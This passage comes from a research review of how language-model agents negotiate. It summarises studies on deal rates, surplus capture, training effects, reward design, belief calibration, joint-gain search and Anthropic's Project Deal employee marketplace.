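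By Myerson and Satterthwaite's method, the rules that produce the largest total gain for the $200 Craigslist item allow a sale only if the buyer's reservation price is at least about $14 above the seller's. These rules complete about 89 percent of the worthwhile sales and capture about 99 percent of the total gain. No other rules that satisfy the theorem's conditions would complete more sales. These conditions allow a smaller share of worthwhile sales when an item's past prices are closer together. For one of the paper's Amazon items, a hair dryer that had sold for between $365 and $430, the maximum is a little over 70 percent.

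The models therefore probably agreed at least as often as ideal bargainers would have. They could have agreed more often because honest agents can complete more sales than ideal ones, and several of these models may have been less skilled at hiding their reservation prices than the theory assumes. The comparison is rough because the theoretical limit on sales depends on the mix of items, and the theorem assumes that both sides know how the reservation prices were drawn, which the models did not.

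Ideal bargainers would lose only sales with little to gain. A deal rate also doesn't show whether the failed deals were of this kind, and the paper breaks down its results by reservation price instead of by surplus. In the fifth of negotiations where the buyer could pay most, Flash still missed about 10 percent of deals as a buyer, while o3 missed under 2 percent. Buyers who could pay more usually had more room to bargain, so some of Flash's failures were probably errors rather than an unavoidable result of hidden prices.

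### Training a model to hold out, and then to give in

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the supervised fine-tuning stage, the models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, an older and larger model, as it haggled with itself. In the reinforcement learning stage, they negotiated against GPT-4.1. Each model attempted each negotiation eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

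The researchers tested the models before training and after each stage, in 19,200 negotiations altogether. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 for items with a possible gain. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share, which is roughly the fraction of the available surplus that the model obtained.

| Model and role | Deal rate (untrained → imitation → reinforcement learning) | Surplus share when it agreed | Share of all available surplus |
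|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% → 86% → 70% | 22% → 41% → 20% | 16% → 35% → 14% |
| 8B seller | 80% → 70% → 78% | 33% → 61% → 32% | 26% → 43% → 25% |
| 14B buyer | 97% → 72% → 96% | 23% → 45% → 22% | 23% → 32% → 21% |
| 14B seller | 97% → 49% → 99% | 39% → 58% → 40% | 38% → 29% → 40% |

Imitation raised the surplus share in every case, often nearly doubling it, but usually lowered the deal rate. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had bargained so poorly before training that learning the basics improved both measures. (This model's starting deal rate is 53.5 percent in the paper's text but higher in its table.) The pattern held against o3-mini, an OpenAI model that neither had trained against, so the models had not simply learned how to handle GPT-4.1.

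This firmness helped the 8B seller, whose better terms outweighed its lost deals, but it hurt the 14B seller, whose share of the available surplus fell from 38 to 29 percent. Before training, the 14B seller had closed nearly all its deals with GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. Afterwards it missed half of those with GPT-4.1 and 59 percent of those with o3-mini, far more than private information can easily explain. Its behaviour fits the definition of stubbornness better than anything in the tournament. DeepSeek-R1's habits may have worked between copies of DeepSeek-R1 and failed with a partner that conceded at a different pace, much as the small agents in the fairness experiments failed with partners from other training runs.

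Reinforcement learning reversed almost all of this. Deal rates rose again, except for the 8B buyer's, and surplus shares fell back to about where they were before any training. So models with the same origins were accommodating, then firm, then accommodating again, depending on when in training the researchers tested them.

The 8B seller's ability to avoid losses followed the same pattern. When no gain was possible, the untrained model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4 percent of negotiations. Imitation cut this rate to 0.5 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 4 percent. Against o3-mini, the final rate was 6.5 percent, higher than before training. The 14B seller almost never sold at a loss at any stage.

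### A reward that treated refusals and losses alike

Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the formula that scored each negotiation. The model could earn up to 1.5 points for writing valid commands and keeping its offers consistent, and up to one more point for its share of the surplus. It got zero for its share of the surplus if it made no deal or made a deal at a loss.

Suppose a seller needs $100 and the buyer's final offer is $95. Accepting would lose $5, but accepting and refusing both score zero, so training gives the seller no reason to refuse. If the final offer is $105, accepting scores a little and refusing scores zero. Only closing a deal can therefore earn a positive score. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that this scoring taught the models to close deals and erased the selectivity they had learned by imitation. They suggest penalising loss-making deals directly, training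 against a variety of opponents, and teaching models to respect their limits before teaching them to maximise gains.

Their explanation fits the loss-making deals well but is less convincing for the surplus. The last column of the table approximates the average score for surplus on these items. Averaged over both roles, this score fell from about 39 to 20 percent for the 8B model during reinforcement learning and stayed at about 30 percent for the 14B model. If the models had been learning to raise this part of the score, the 8B model should have stayed firm, because firmness was earning it more.

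The consistency points may have contributed. A model lost a quarter of a point if it accepted an offer worse than one it had already refused. A seller that turned down $120 and later settled for $115 was penalized, while one that took the $120 avoided that risk. Such a rule would discourage holding out, and would also discourage models that did hold out from making a late concession to save the deal. The researchers did not test this by training the same models with a different reward. The experiment is strong evidence that the stage of training changes how firmly a model bargains, but weaker evidence about which part of the reward was responsible.

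### Other rewards and other opponents

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that did separate refusals from losses. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself, which they prevented from selling below cost. The buyer scored its share of the surplus for a profitable deal, zero for walking away, and a negative number for a deal at a loss. If it offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended with a score of minus one.

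At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its budget. Over the first dozen training iterations, it learned to open much lower, and between the 12th and 20th its offers were so low that talks often ended in deadlock. It then learned to concede and to argue for its prices, and its share of the surplus recovered through about the 60th iteration. Liu and colleagues report that the finished model obtained more surplus than models over ten times its size.

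A developer who stopped this training after 15 iterations would have released a stubborn agent, even though the reward was sound and the stubbornness was temporary. The result also shows that a reward of zero for walking away need not make a model too eager to close a deal. It doesn't prove that the penalty for losses caused the difference from Bergemann and colleagues' result, because the model, the goods and the opponent also differed.

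Penalizing failed negotiations does not reliably make a model bargain less aggressively either. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. The reward ran from 0 for the seller's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with a 0.3-point penalty for failing to agree, so even the worst contract was better than none. After training, the smallest model still got better terms but reached fewer deals, the opposite of the change in the Qwen3 models, and its overall score did not change significantly.

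Larger adjustments at each training step made the small models much better, so some apparent limits on what a model can learn about bargaining may come from the training settings. With these larger steps, the two biggest models also came to open much as o3 did. One named ambitious terms in its first message in 77 percent of its negotiations, and the other did so in nearly 100 percent. Those terms would have been worth about 0.75 to the models if the buyer had accepted, and their final deals were worth about 0.13 less. Tabacof and Joglekar cannot say whether the openings caused the gains, and they trained each model only once per setting.

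Their results also illustrate the danger of learning from too few opponents. One version of the smallest model improved much more against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners than against a buyer from another company. De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, found a more severe failure in a simulated freight market, where several carriers compete for customers. They tested a small program that had learned by reinforcement in isolated negotiations, so it had never bargained with a customer who had other offers. It found a customer 62 percent of the time in a balanced market, but only 16 percent of the time when customers became scarce and rivals competed for them.

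### Newer models against a known opponent

In a tournament between language models, a poor result may be either side's fault. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with TERMS-Bench, a test in which every model negotiates with the same program. The program has a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a temperament. It makes its own decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. Because the researchers know how the program works, they can calculate the best strategy for a player who has to infer the hidden facts from the program's behaviour. This strategy is ideal only against this program, but it gives the researchers a standard for judging the models, which the tournament lacked.

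Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them newer than the five in the tournament, in 1,800 negotiations each. They also tested simple rules that, with every offer, conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit. The table gives some of the results for negotiations with a possible gain. Its middle column counts a missed deal as zero surplus.

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Share of all available surplus | Compared with the best strategy |
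|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 22% |
| Rule that concedes 30% | 99.9% | 39% | 43% |
| Rule that concedes 10% | 94.5% | 29% | 33% |
| Rule that concedes 1% | 92.2% | 27% | 31% |

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the models reached nearly every possible deal, and almost none made a deal when no gain was possible. Doubao agreed most often but got much less than Claude, which supports the conclusion that accommodating bargainers get less. The rule that barely conceded had the fewest deals and the smallest share of the three, which supports the distinction between being demanding and refusing to move. However, the trade-off that o3 avoided did appear among the top models. GLM-5.1 got better terms than Claude when it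 agreed, but it agreed less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Even the best models captured about a quarter less surplus than the best strategy would have. Because they missed few deals, most of that surplus went to the other side. They are therefore imperfect bargainers by the strict definition, but their mistakes destroy little surplus.

To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues had the models report in every round what they believed about the program's reservation price, urgency and temperament. For the leading models, the errors in these beliefs did not shrink over ten rounds, even though each round brought more evidence. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities that the evidence supported, it closed only 1 percent of its gap to the best strategy, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than before. All 13 models got less surplus when the program's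 messages contained honest clues to its temperament than when they contained none. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much, while messages that applied pressure made their bargaining brittle.

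## Language models that understand the other side and still miss good trades

Accurate beliefs hardly improved Claude Opus 4.7's bargaining in the test by Zhang and colleagues, so understanding the other side may not be enough to reach a good agreement. An agent can miss one because it is wrong about what the other side wants or will accept, because it fails to act on correct beliefs, or because it never checks whether some available agreement would benefit everyone.

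Suppose A and B are dividing land and energy. A mostly needs energy to calculate digits of pi, and B mostly needs land for its sunflowers. If A wrongly believes that B wants the energy, it may guard the wrong resource. Better information would correct that mistake, but A could miss a good trade even if it knew that B wants land. It might fail to use that knowledge and hand over the land without asking for energy in return. Or it might never look for a trade that benefits both sides, and only compare ways of getting more land and more energy for itself.

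### Buying a car with a list of the other side's priorities

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether language models bargain better when they know what the other side wants. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. Contracts were scored for each agent from 0 (no better than no deal) to 1 (the best possible contract for that agent).

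Two sides can both gain from a trade when they weight the issues differently. If a luxury interior raises the buyer's utility by 0.10 and lowers the seller's by 0.02, while a higher price raises the seller's utility by 0.08 and lowers the buyer's by 0.04, then exchanging the interior for the higher price raises each side's utility by 0.06.

The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. The instructions told informed agents to use the list for their own benefit, to demand something for every concession and to leave the other side just enough to accept. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B played both roles, with these results:

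| Who had the list | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it may be due to chance, but a seller that exploited the list should have gained a lot. When DeepSeek-R1 played both roles, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score, by 0.070, and the seller's fell by 0.016.

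These averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If failed negotiations count as zero for both sides, giving the list only to the Qwen3 seller left the buyer no better off and cut the combined score from about 0.95 to 0.87. DeepSeek-R1's negotiations did not fail more often when only the seller had the list, so the drop may be specific to Qwen3 or due to chance.

### Concessions with nothing in return

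The informed agents did not overlook the list. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's written reasoning and extract the preferences that the agent attributed to the other side. A preference counted as correct if it was among the other side's five most important and pointed in the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed agents were correct about 70 percent of the time, much more often than uninformed agents, who still did better than chance. In one case, the buyer correctly named the seller's top three priorities (a higher price, a sedan and annual service) before either side had made an offer.

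This accuracy mostly shows that the models read and remembered their instructions. It is little evidence of whether they could work out a stranger's priorities, but it rules out ignorance as the reason the informed seller gained nothing.

The researchers checked whether offers that moved towards what an agent thought the other side wanted also improved the agent's own most important terms. On average they did not, and sometimes they made those terms worse. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least for its concessions. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers did not charge more for giving up their preferred model or interior. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from the price when the buyer gave way.

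In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price tracked the first price that either side named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. Naming an opening price had helped o3 as a seller in the price tournament. In the sedan negotiations, the agents seem to have relied on the opening price instead of working out what each side valued.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this generosity, because they told agents to trade strategically but also stressed that making a deal was important and that agents should seriously consider reasonable offers. A seller that gives too much away bargains poorly, but the buyer gains what the seller loses. The models also made some use of the information. In a second experiment, informing both sides cut the average distance between the contract and the nearest efficient one from 0.084 to 0.053.

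The failed negotiations are a clearer waste. Without a deal, an agent did only as well as it would have under the worst contract within its permitted ranges. The two sides' ranges overlapped on every term, so almost any contract in the overlap was better for both than no deal. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem cannot explain these failures, because it applies when neither side can be sure that a trade makes sense. Here a good contract always existed, although the agents did not know each other's ranges.

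### A template for making trades

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to make the models bargain more strategically. Before every offer, each agent had to name a term it would concede and a term it wanted in return, then combine the two into a package. This should have helped if the models' only problem had been not asking for something in return.

The template did not make the contracts more efficient. With both sides informed, the distance from an efficient contract was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it. The buyer's score fell from 0.725 to 0.696 and the seller's rose from 0.440 to 0.463, changes small enough to be due to chance. The failure rate rose from 13 to 20 percent. That rise may also be due to chance, because negotiations in the same untreated condition, with neither side informed, failed 13 percent of the time in one experiment and 5 percent in the other. With DeepSeek-R1,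 the failure rate rose only from 11 to 13 percent.

In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment if the seller would allow $7,000 for the old car. The seller replied that it would include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller rejected the allowance the buyer had just asked for and ignored the down payment it had offered. A good sequence of offers would build on the parts of a package that both sides liked. The template covered only one move at a time, so the models still had to plan the sequence themselves.

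### Three votes on one offer

The car buyers and sellers could not see each other's exact preferences, but Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, made all the payoffs public. Three copies of a model each represented a group and were told to get the most for it. One copy asked for a plan, another chose a single plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. Unless everyone voted yes, each group got its outside option, a fallback payoff.

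In one game the payoffs were as follows:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group the most points, 77. The requesting group would have lost nine points, so its representative voted no and everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended with 41 points instead of the 57 it would have gotten from the other compromise. Its offer made sense only if it saw at least a 44 percent chance that the requester would vote for its own loss, because 0.44 × 77 + 0.56 × 41 is about 57. Judging by the votes alone, the requester would look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a plan that helped everyone.

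Ali ran 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, another Alibaba model, and played each game twice. In one version the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. Both versions gave the proposer the same payoffs, request and reminder that the plan needed three yes votes. The counts raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60. In 26 games only the version with the counts led to such an agreement, and in one game only the version without them did.

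Two of the four plans in each game benefited all three groups, so a proposer choosing at random would put one of them on the ballot half the time. The model did far worse than chance without the counts and about as well as chance with them. The group that stood to lose asked for a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, so the model could have done better by proposing what that group requested.

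The voters, who never saw the counts, made no such mistakes. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative of the threatened group rejected all 83 offers that would have cost it points. These results are less impressive than they sound, because voters saw each offer compared directly with their own fallback, and Ali had used the model only after it passed a test that included rejecting losing offers.

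The proposer had every fact it needed, so it seems to have failed to search for a joint gain. But it may instead have misread a rival's intentions by expecting the threatened group to give way. The counts didn't predict any votes, and their large effect suggests that the model had not checked who would gain. Ali cautions that a proposer could also succeed by picking any plan marked with a three, without working out how anyone would vote.

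OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed the same weakness under a different rule in an earlier experiment. It played 12 games with conflicting interests, each twice under each voting rule, and one of eight plans benefited all three groups. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at some group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. Requiring everyone's consent protected the groups that stood to lose, but it left all three with the fallback in the other 22 cases. The proposers were not the only ones who missed the plan that benefited everyone. Under unanimity, the other two representatives did not suggest it in any of their 24 counteroffers.

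The experiments tested few models, and only Qwen3-Next-80B took the test of the counts with real votes. In each game, one model played all three roles. The games had a short list of plans and one final offer, so they don't show how often models would miss joint gains in an open-ended negotiation.

### How well models judge a partner

Agents in real disputes are rarely told the other side's priorities or payoffs. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) measured how accurately models infer priorities from conversation. They used transcripts of people negotiating over food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had privately ranked the three goods. At 1,054 points in 150 conversations, a model had to assign a probability to each of the six possible rankings.

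Their measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct ranking and 0 for the others. Certainty about the correct ranking scores 0 and certainty about a wrong one scores 0.333. Giving every ranking the same probability scores

(1/6) × [(5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)²] ≈ 0.139.

A 70-billion-parameter model with ordinary instructions scored 0.194, worse than if it had admitted complete ignorance. It probably did know something, since a model that was always certain would get this score if it was right about 42 percent of the time, much more often than a random guesser. But it was overconfident, though the method may exaggerate this because it uses each answer's share of five responses as the model's probability for that answer.

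Cui and Lin also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to report probabilities, using examples from a system that updated its beliefs step by step. It scored 0.114, so a much smaller model can be better calibrated if its training targets calibration. But the model often did not act on its beliefs. In 181 turns that called for a decision, the ranking it considered most likely was correct 116 times. In 67 of those 116 turns, it did not take the action recommended for its beliefs. It followed the recommendation 42 percent of the time, whether its beliefs were right or wrong. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable, because the recommendation came from a fixed rule that counted the partner's gain as much as the agent's own.

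Zhang and colleagues measured how well calibrated newer models were about the other side by averaging each model's errors about the simulated bargainer's reservation price, urgency and temperament, with 0 as a perfect score. Scores for the 13 models ranged from 0.21 for Grok 4.20 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and temperament was the largest source of error. GPT-4o-mini, by far the weakest bargainer, scored 0.25, better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok captured less of the surplus than Gemini (60 against 64 percent), so more accurate beliefs about the other side did not go with better bargaining among these models.

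A model's wrong belief about its opponent can also sustain itself. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. One was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, so the best reply is steady cooperation. As mutual betrayals accumulated, the model increasingly concluded that tit-for-tat was a program that always betrays, so it kept betraying and tit-for-tat kept betraying in return. In about 95 percent of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had considered the correct answer earlier in its reasoning and dropped it.

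The model saw only the last ten rounds, and the two programs look the same after ten mutual betrayals. Its belief fit the evidence, but its own play had produced that evidence. If it had cooperated once, it would have learned which program it faced. The same misreading would do far more harm in a military crisis than in a game for points.

None of these studies measured whether models overestimate their chances of winning a fight. Such optimism can leave no deal that both sides would accept.

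### Would greater capability remove these failures?

Better reasoning should reduce wrong beliefs, but there is little sign of this so far among the 13 models in the simulated price negotiations, where the newest were not consistently better calibrated than one from 2024. Even a good reasoner can learn only so much about a rival that hides its intentions. More capable agents might still do better by testing their beliefs, as they could have done against tit-for-tat by cooperating.

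The evidence is more encouraging on the failure to act on correct beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three mid-sized models that repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to read the opponent's strategy from the numbers inside each model. Acting on what the probe found would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and they were biased towards the option labelled "A". With GPT-5.4 mini, a newer OpenAI model, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three. A negotiation over ten terms offers far more choices.

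Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they told models the simulated bargainer's actual reservation price, urgency and temperament. GPT-4o-mini still missed about 98 percent of the gain available from playing the best strategy. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the best strategy, but this doesn't make it an ideal bargainer, because that strategy had to rely on probabilities while Claude knew the facts. The result does show that a stronger model can use facts it is sure of, but in a real dispute it would mostly have only probabilities about its rivals.

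A model's failure to search for joint gains looks easiest to fix when there are few options. The proposer in the voting game only had to compare nine numbers with three fallbacks, and a short column of counts was enough to change its choice. Open-ended negotiations are harder. The car sale had 810 combinations of model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories before anyone mentioned a price, and neither side knew exactly what each was worth to the other. Extra computing power would help a model go through the combinations, but the model would still need to know what the other side valued.

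Fixing one failure but not the others could make conflict more likely. In the earlier example where A didn't know how much a fight would harm B, an accommodating A that ignored its own estimates could make the smaller demand and never fight. If A acted on those estimates, it would make the larger demand and end up in a fight 40 percent of the time.

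## Claude agents that traded real goods for their users

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents represented people who had things to sell. They had to find out who wanted what, name prices and close deals in ordinary conversation, without the short list of plans that the voters chose from or the ten fixed terms that the car buyers and sellers had to settle.

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then met in a channel on Anthropic's Slack, where they took turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal.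 No human intervened, even to approve a purchase.

Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, but participants learned which one only after they filled in a survey. They then met and exchanged the goods.

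The agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one exchange that Anthropic published from an all-Opus market, an agent looking for a bike announced that it could spend up to $100. The owner's agent asked for about $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, the buyer offered $55, and they settled at the midpoint, $65. An ideal buyer would not have revealed its budget, and an ideal seller would probably have used that information to ask for more than $75. Revealing the budget did the buyer little harm because the seller did not bargain hard either.

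### What a better agent was worth

Anthropic used the mixed markets to compare the two models. It estimated the effect on the number of deals by comparing the same people with different agents, and the effect on prices by comparing sales of the same item. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
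|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so an Opus seller gained about 22 percent of a typical price and an Opus buyer saved about 20 percent. These percentages are somewhat high because the dollar effects are averages, which a few expensive items can raise. Against the mean price of $20.05, they are 13 and 12 percent. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the buyer's effect in the table, so part of it probably comes from differences in what the agents traded. Anthropic also warns that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities,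 the price estimates may overstate their advantage.

*Project Deal* compares its results with an earlier experiment on model size, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which larger Qwen models got better deals than smaller ones as both buyers and sellers. In that experiment, the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's, while in the Claude markets the two mattered almost equally.

The two extra deals are a large advantage, since the average person in the real market took part in about 5.4. They don't show that better agents create more trade, because Opus agents may have made deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The four markets produced 782 deals, and the three that were not real averaged about 199 each. Unless the second all-Opus market was unusually busy, replacing half the agents with a weaker model did not reduce trade.

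People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets and asked how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had no reason to reject an unequal deal that looked fair to them, but two AI systems dividing land and energy might track their shares more closely.

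### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, while others told their agents to haggle hard and open with low offers. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining. These people's items sold for roughly $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was not a significant difference either. Asking for aggressive bargaining also had no significant effect on whether an item sold.

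The agents' habits from training may have outweighed a line in their instructions. Shah and colleagues found something similar in the house sale, where small models made extreme opening offers whether their position was strong or weak. Anthropic's agents could still follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so in every message that Anthropic prints, including the bike negotiation.

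But the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. A rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that aggressive buyers could have done anything from saving about $3 per item to paying about $4 more. Opus saved its buyers $2.45, which is within that range, so we can't conclude that instructions matter less than the choice of model. Anthropic also did not assign the instructions at random. Aggressive sellers may just have owned more valuable things, but a high asking price may also be a form of hard bargaining, in which case controlling for it removes part of the instruction's effect.

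Instructions had a large effect in other experiments. Qian and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other, which Anthropic acknowledges is somewhat in tension with its own finding. The effect was even clearer in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which compared the strategies that models produced for cooperation games under different instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 4.6's neutral strategies scored 1 for cooperation with each other, and its aggressive strategies scored 0. Aggressive strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 0.41 against each other, so the same instruction has different effects on different models.

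These results may be compatible. In a game where the only choice is whether to cooperate, an instruction to be aggressive almost determines the move. In the Claude markets, the agents also had to respect their users' price limits and could lose a sale to someone else. The question matters for misaligned systems because they might have no user telling them how to bargain, or might ignore one, and would then rely on what they learned in training. If Claude's mildness does survive instructions to drop it, a habit of aggression in another system might survive instructions to be reasonable.

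### Trades that should have happened

The agents made 186 deals, but *Project Deal* does not give a deal rate in its text or footnotes, so it is unclear how often they failed to agree. The participants listed more than 500 items, so about two thirds went unsold. Perhaps nobody wanted them at the seller's minimum price, or perhaps the right buyer's agent never made an offer. The interviews recorded some price limits, but in less than ten minutes they could not establish what each person would pay for hundreds of other people's belongings.

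Anthropic reports that 161 items sold at least twice across the four markets. If no item sold twice in the same market, these items account for at most 644 of the 782 deals, so at least 138 items sold in only one market. In each case, some agent had found the item worth buying, yet the same people with the same budgets didn't trade it in the other three. Some of the buyers may have spent their money on something else, and a different model represented some of them in another market. Even so, chance seems to have had a large effect on which gains from trade the agents found.

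Some deals may not have left the user better off. One agent bought its user the same model of snowboard he already owned. A second identical snowboard is probably worth much less to him than the first, though Anthropic was amazed at how accurately Claude had guessed his taste.

The conditions were also unusually friendly. Most items cost little, and a seller who failed to reach a deal kept the item and lost nothing. No agent could take an item by force. The participants were volunteers who would see each other at work, and Anthropic had promised that the exchanges would take place, so an agent had little reason to doubt the other side's word. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

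### Agreement between relatives

All the agents came from one company, so even a large number of deals between them is limited evidence about how agents from rival developers would bargain. Agents that trained together can share a convention that outsiders lack, as the experiments with different fairness norms showed. Meeting in the middle, as the agents did over the bike, is such a convention. It works if both sides treat the midpoint as fair and neither opens with an extreme price to shift it.

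Claude models may also be unusually cooperative with each other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The four larger Claude models, including Opus 4.5, were all between 69 and 71.5 percent, and the two versions of Haiku 4.5 were near 40. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had not. This suggests that two such agents that start by cooperating would mostly continue, while the same agent facing GPT-5 Nano would soon stop. That is an inference, because Affonso tested the larger models only against fixed programs, with one trial per setting. Affonso also found that more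 cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining games, so a market of less cooperative models would not necessarily have closed fewer deals.

An agent may also behave differently because it knows it is dealing with a relative. In the earlier example of a surprise attack, each side gets 50 units if both keep the peace, 40 if both attack, and 25 if it alone keeps the peace. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice as A with probability q, and will otherwise attack. Peace is worth 50q + 25(1 − q) to A, and attacking is worth 40, so A prefers peace if q is above 0.6. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because A's choice does not cause B's, but some language models follow it.

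In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma. Six models never cooperated at a similarity of 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, completing the switch between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, its highest rate, but never at 100 percent.

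At least two agents in the Claude markets knew they were related. One told a seller that it was Claude and wanted 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself, and the seller's agent was delighted to sell them to a fellow Claude. But haggling over a price is not a prisoner's dilemma, and Haiku's odd results make it hard to predict how kinship would affect a market that included Haiku. Kinship is also a matter of degree. Kundu and colleagues cite several findings that models from different companies make similar errors and approach strategic decisions in similar ways, probably in part because they learned from overlapping data.

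### Models from rival developers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had three leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, negotiate wholesale contracts with each other. The seller made goods for $30 each and the buyer resold them for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Profits counted for less with each round of delay, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

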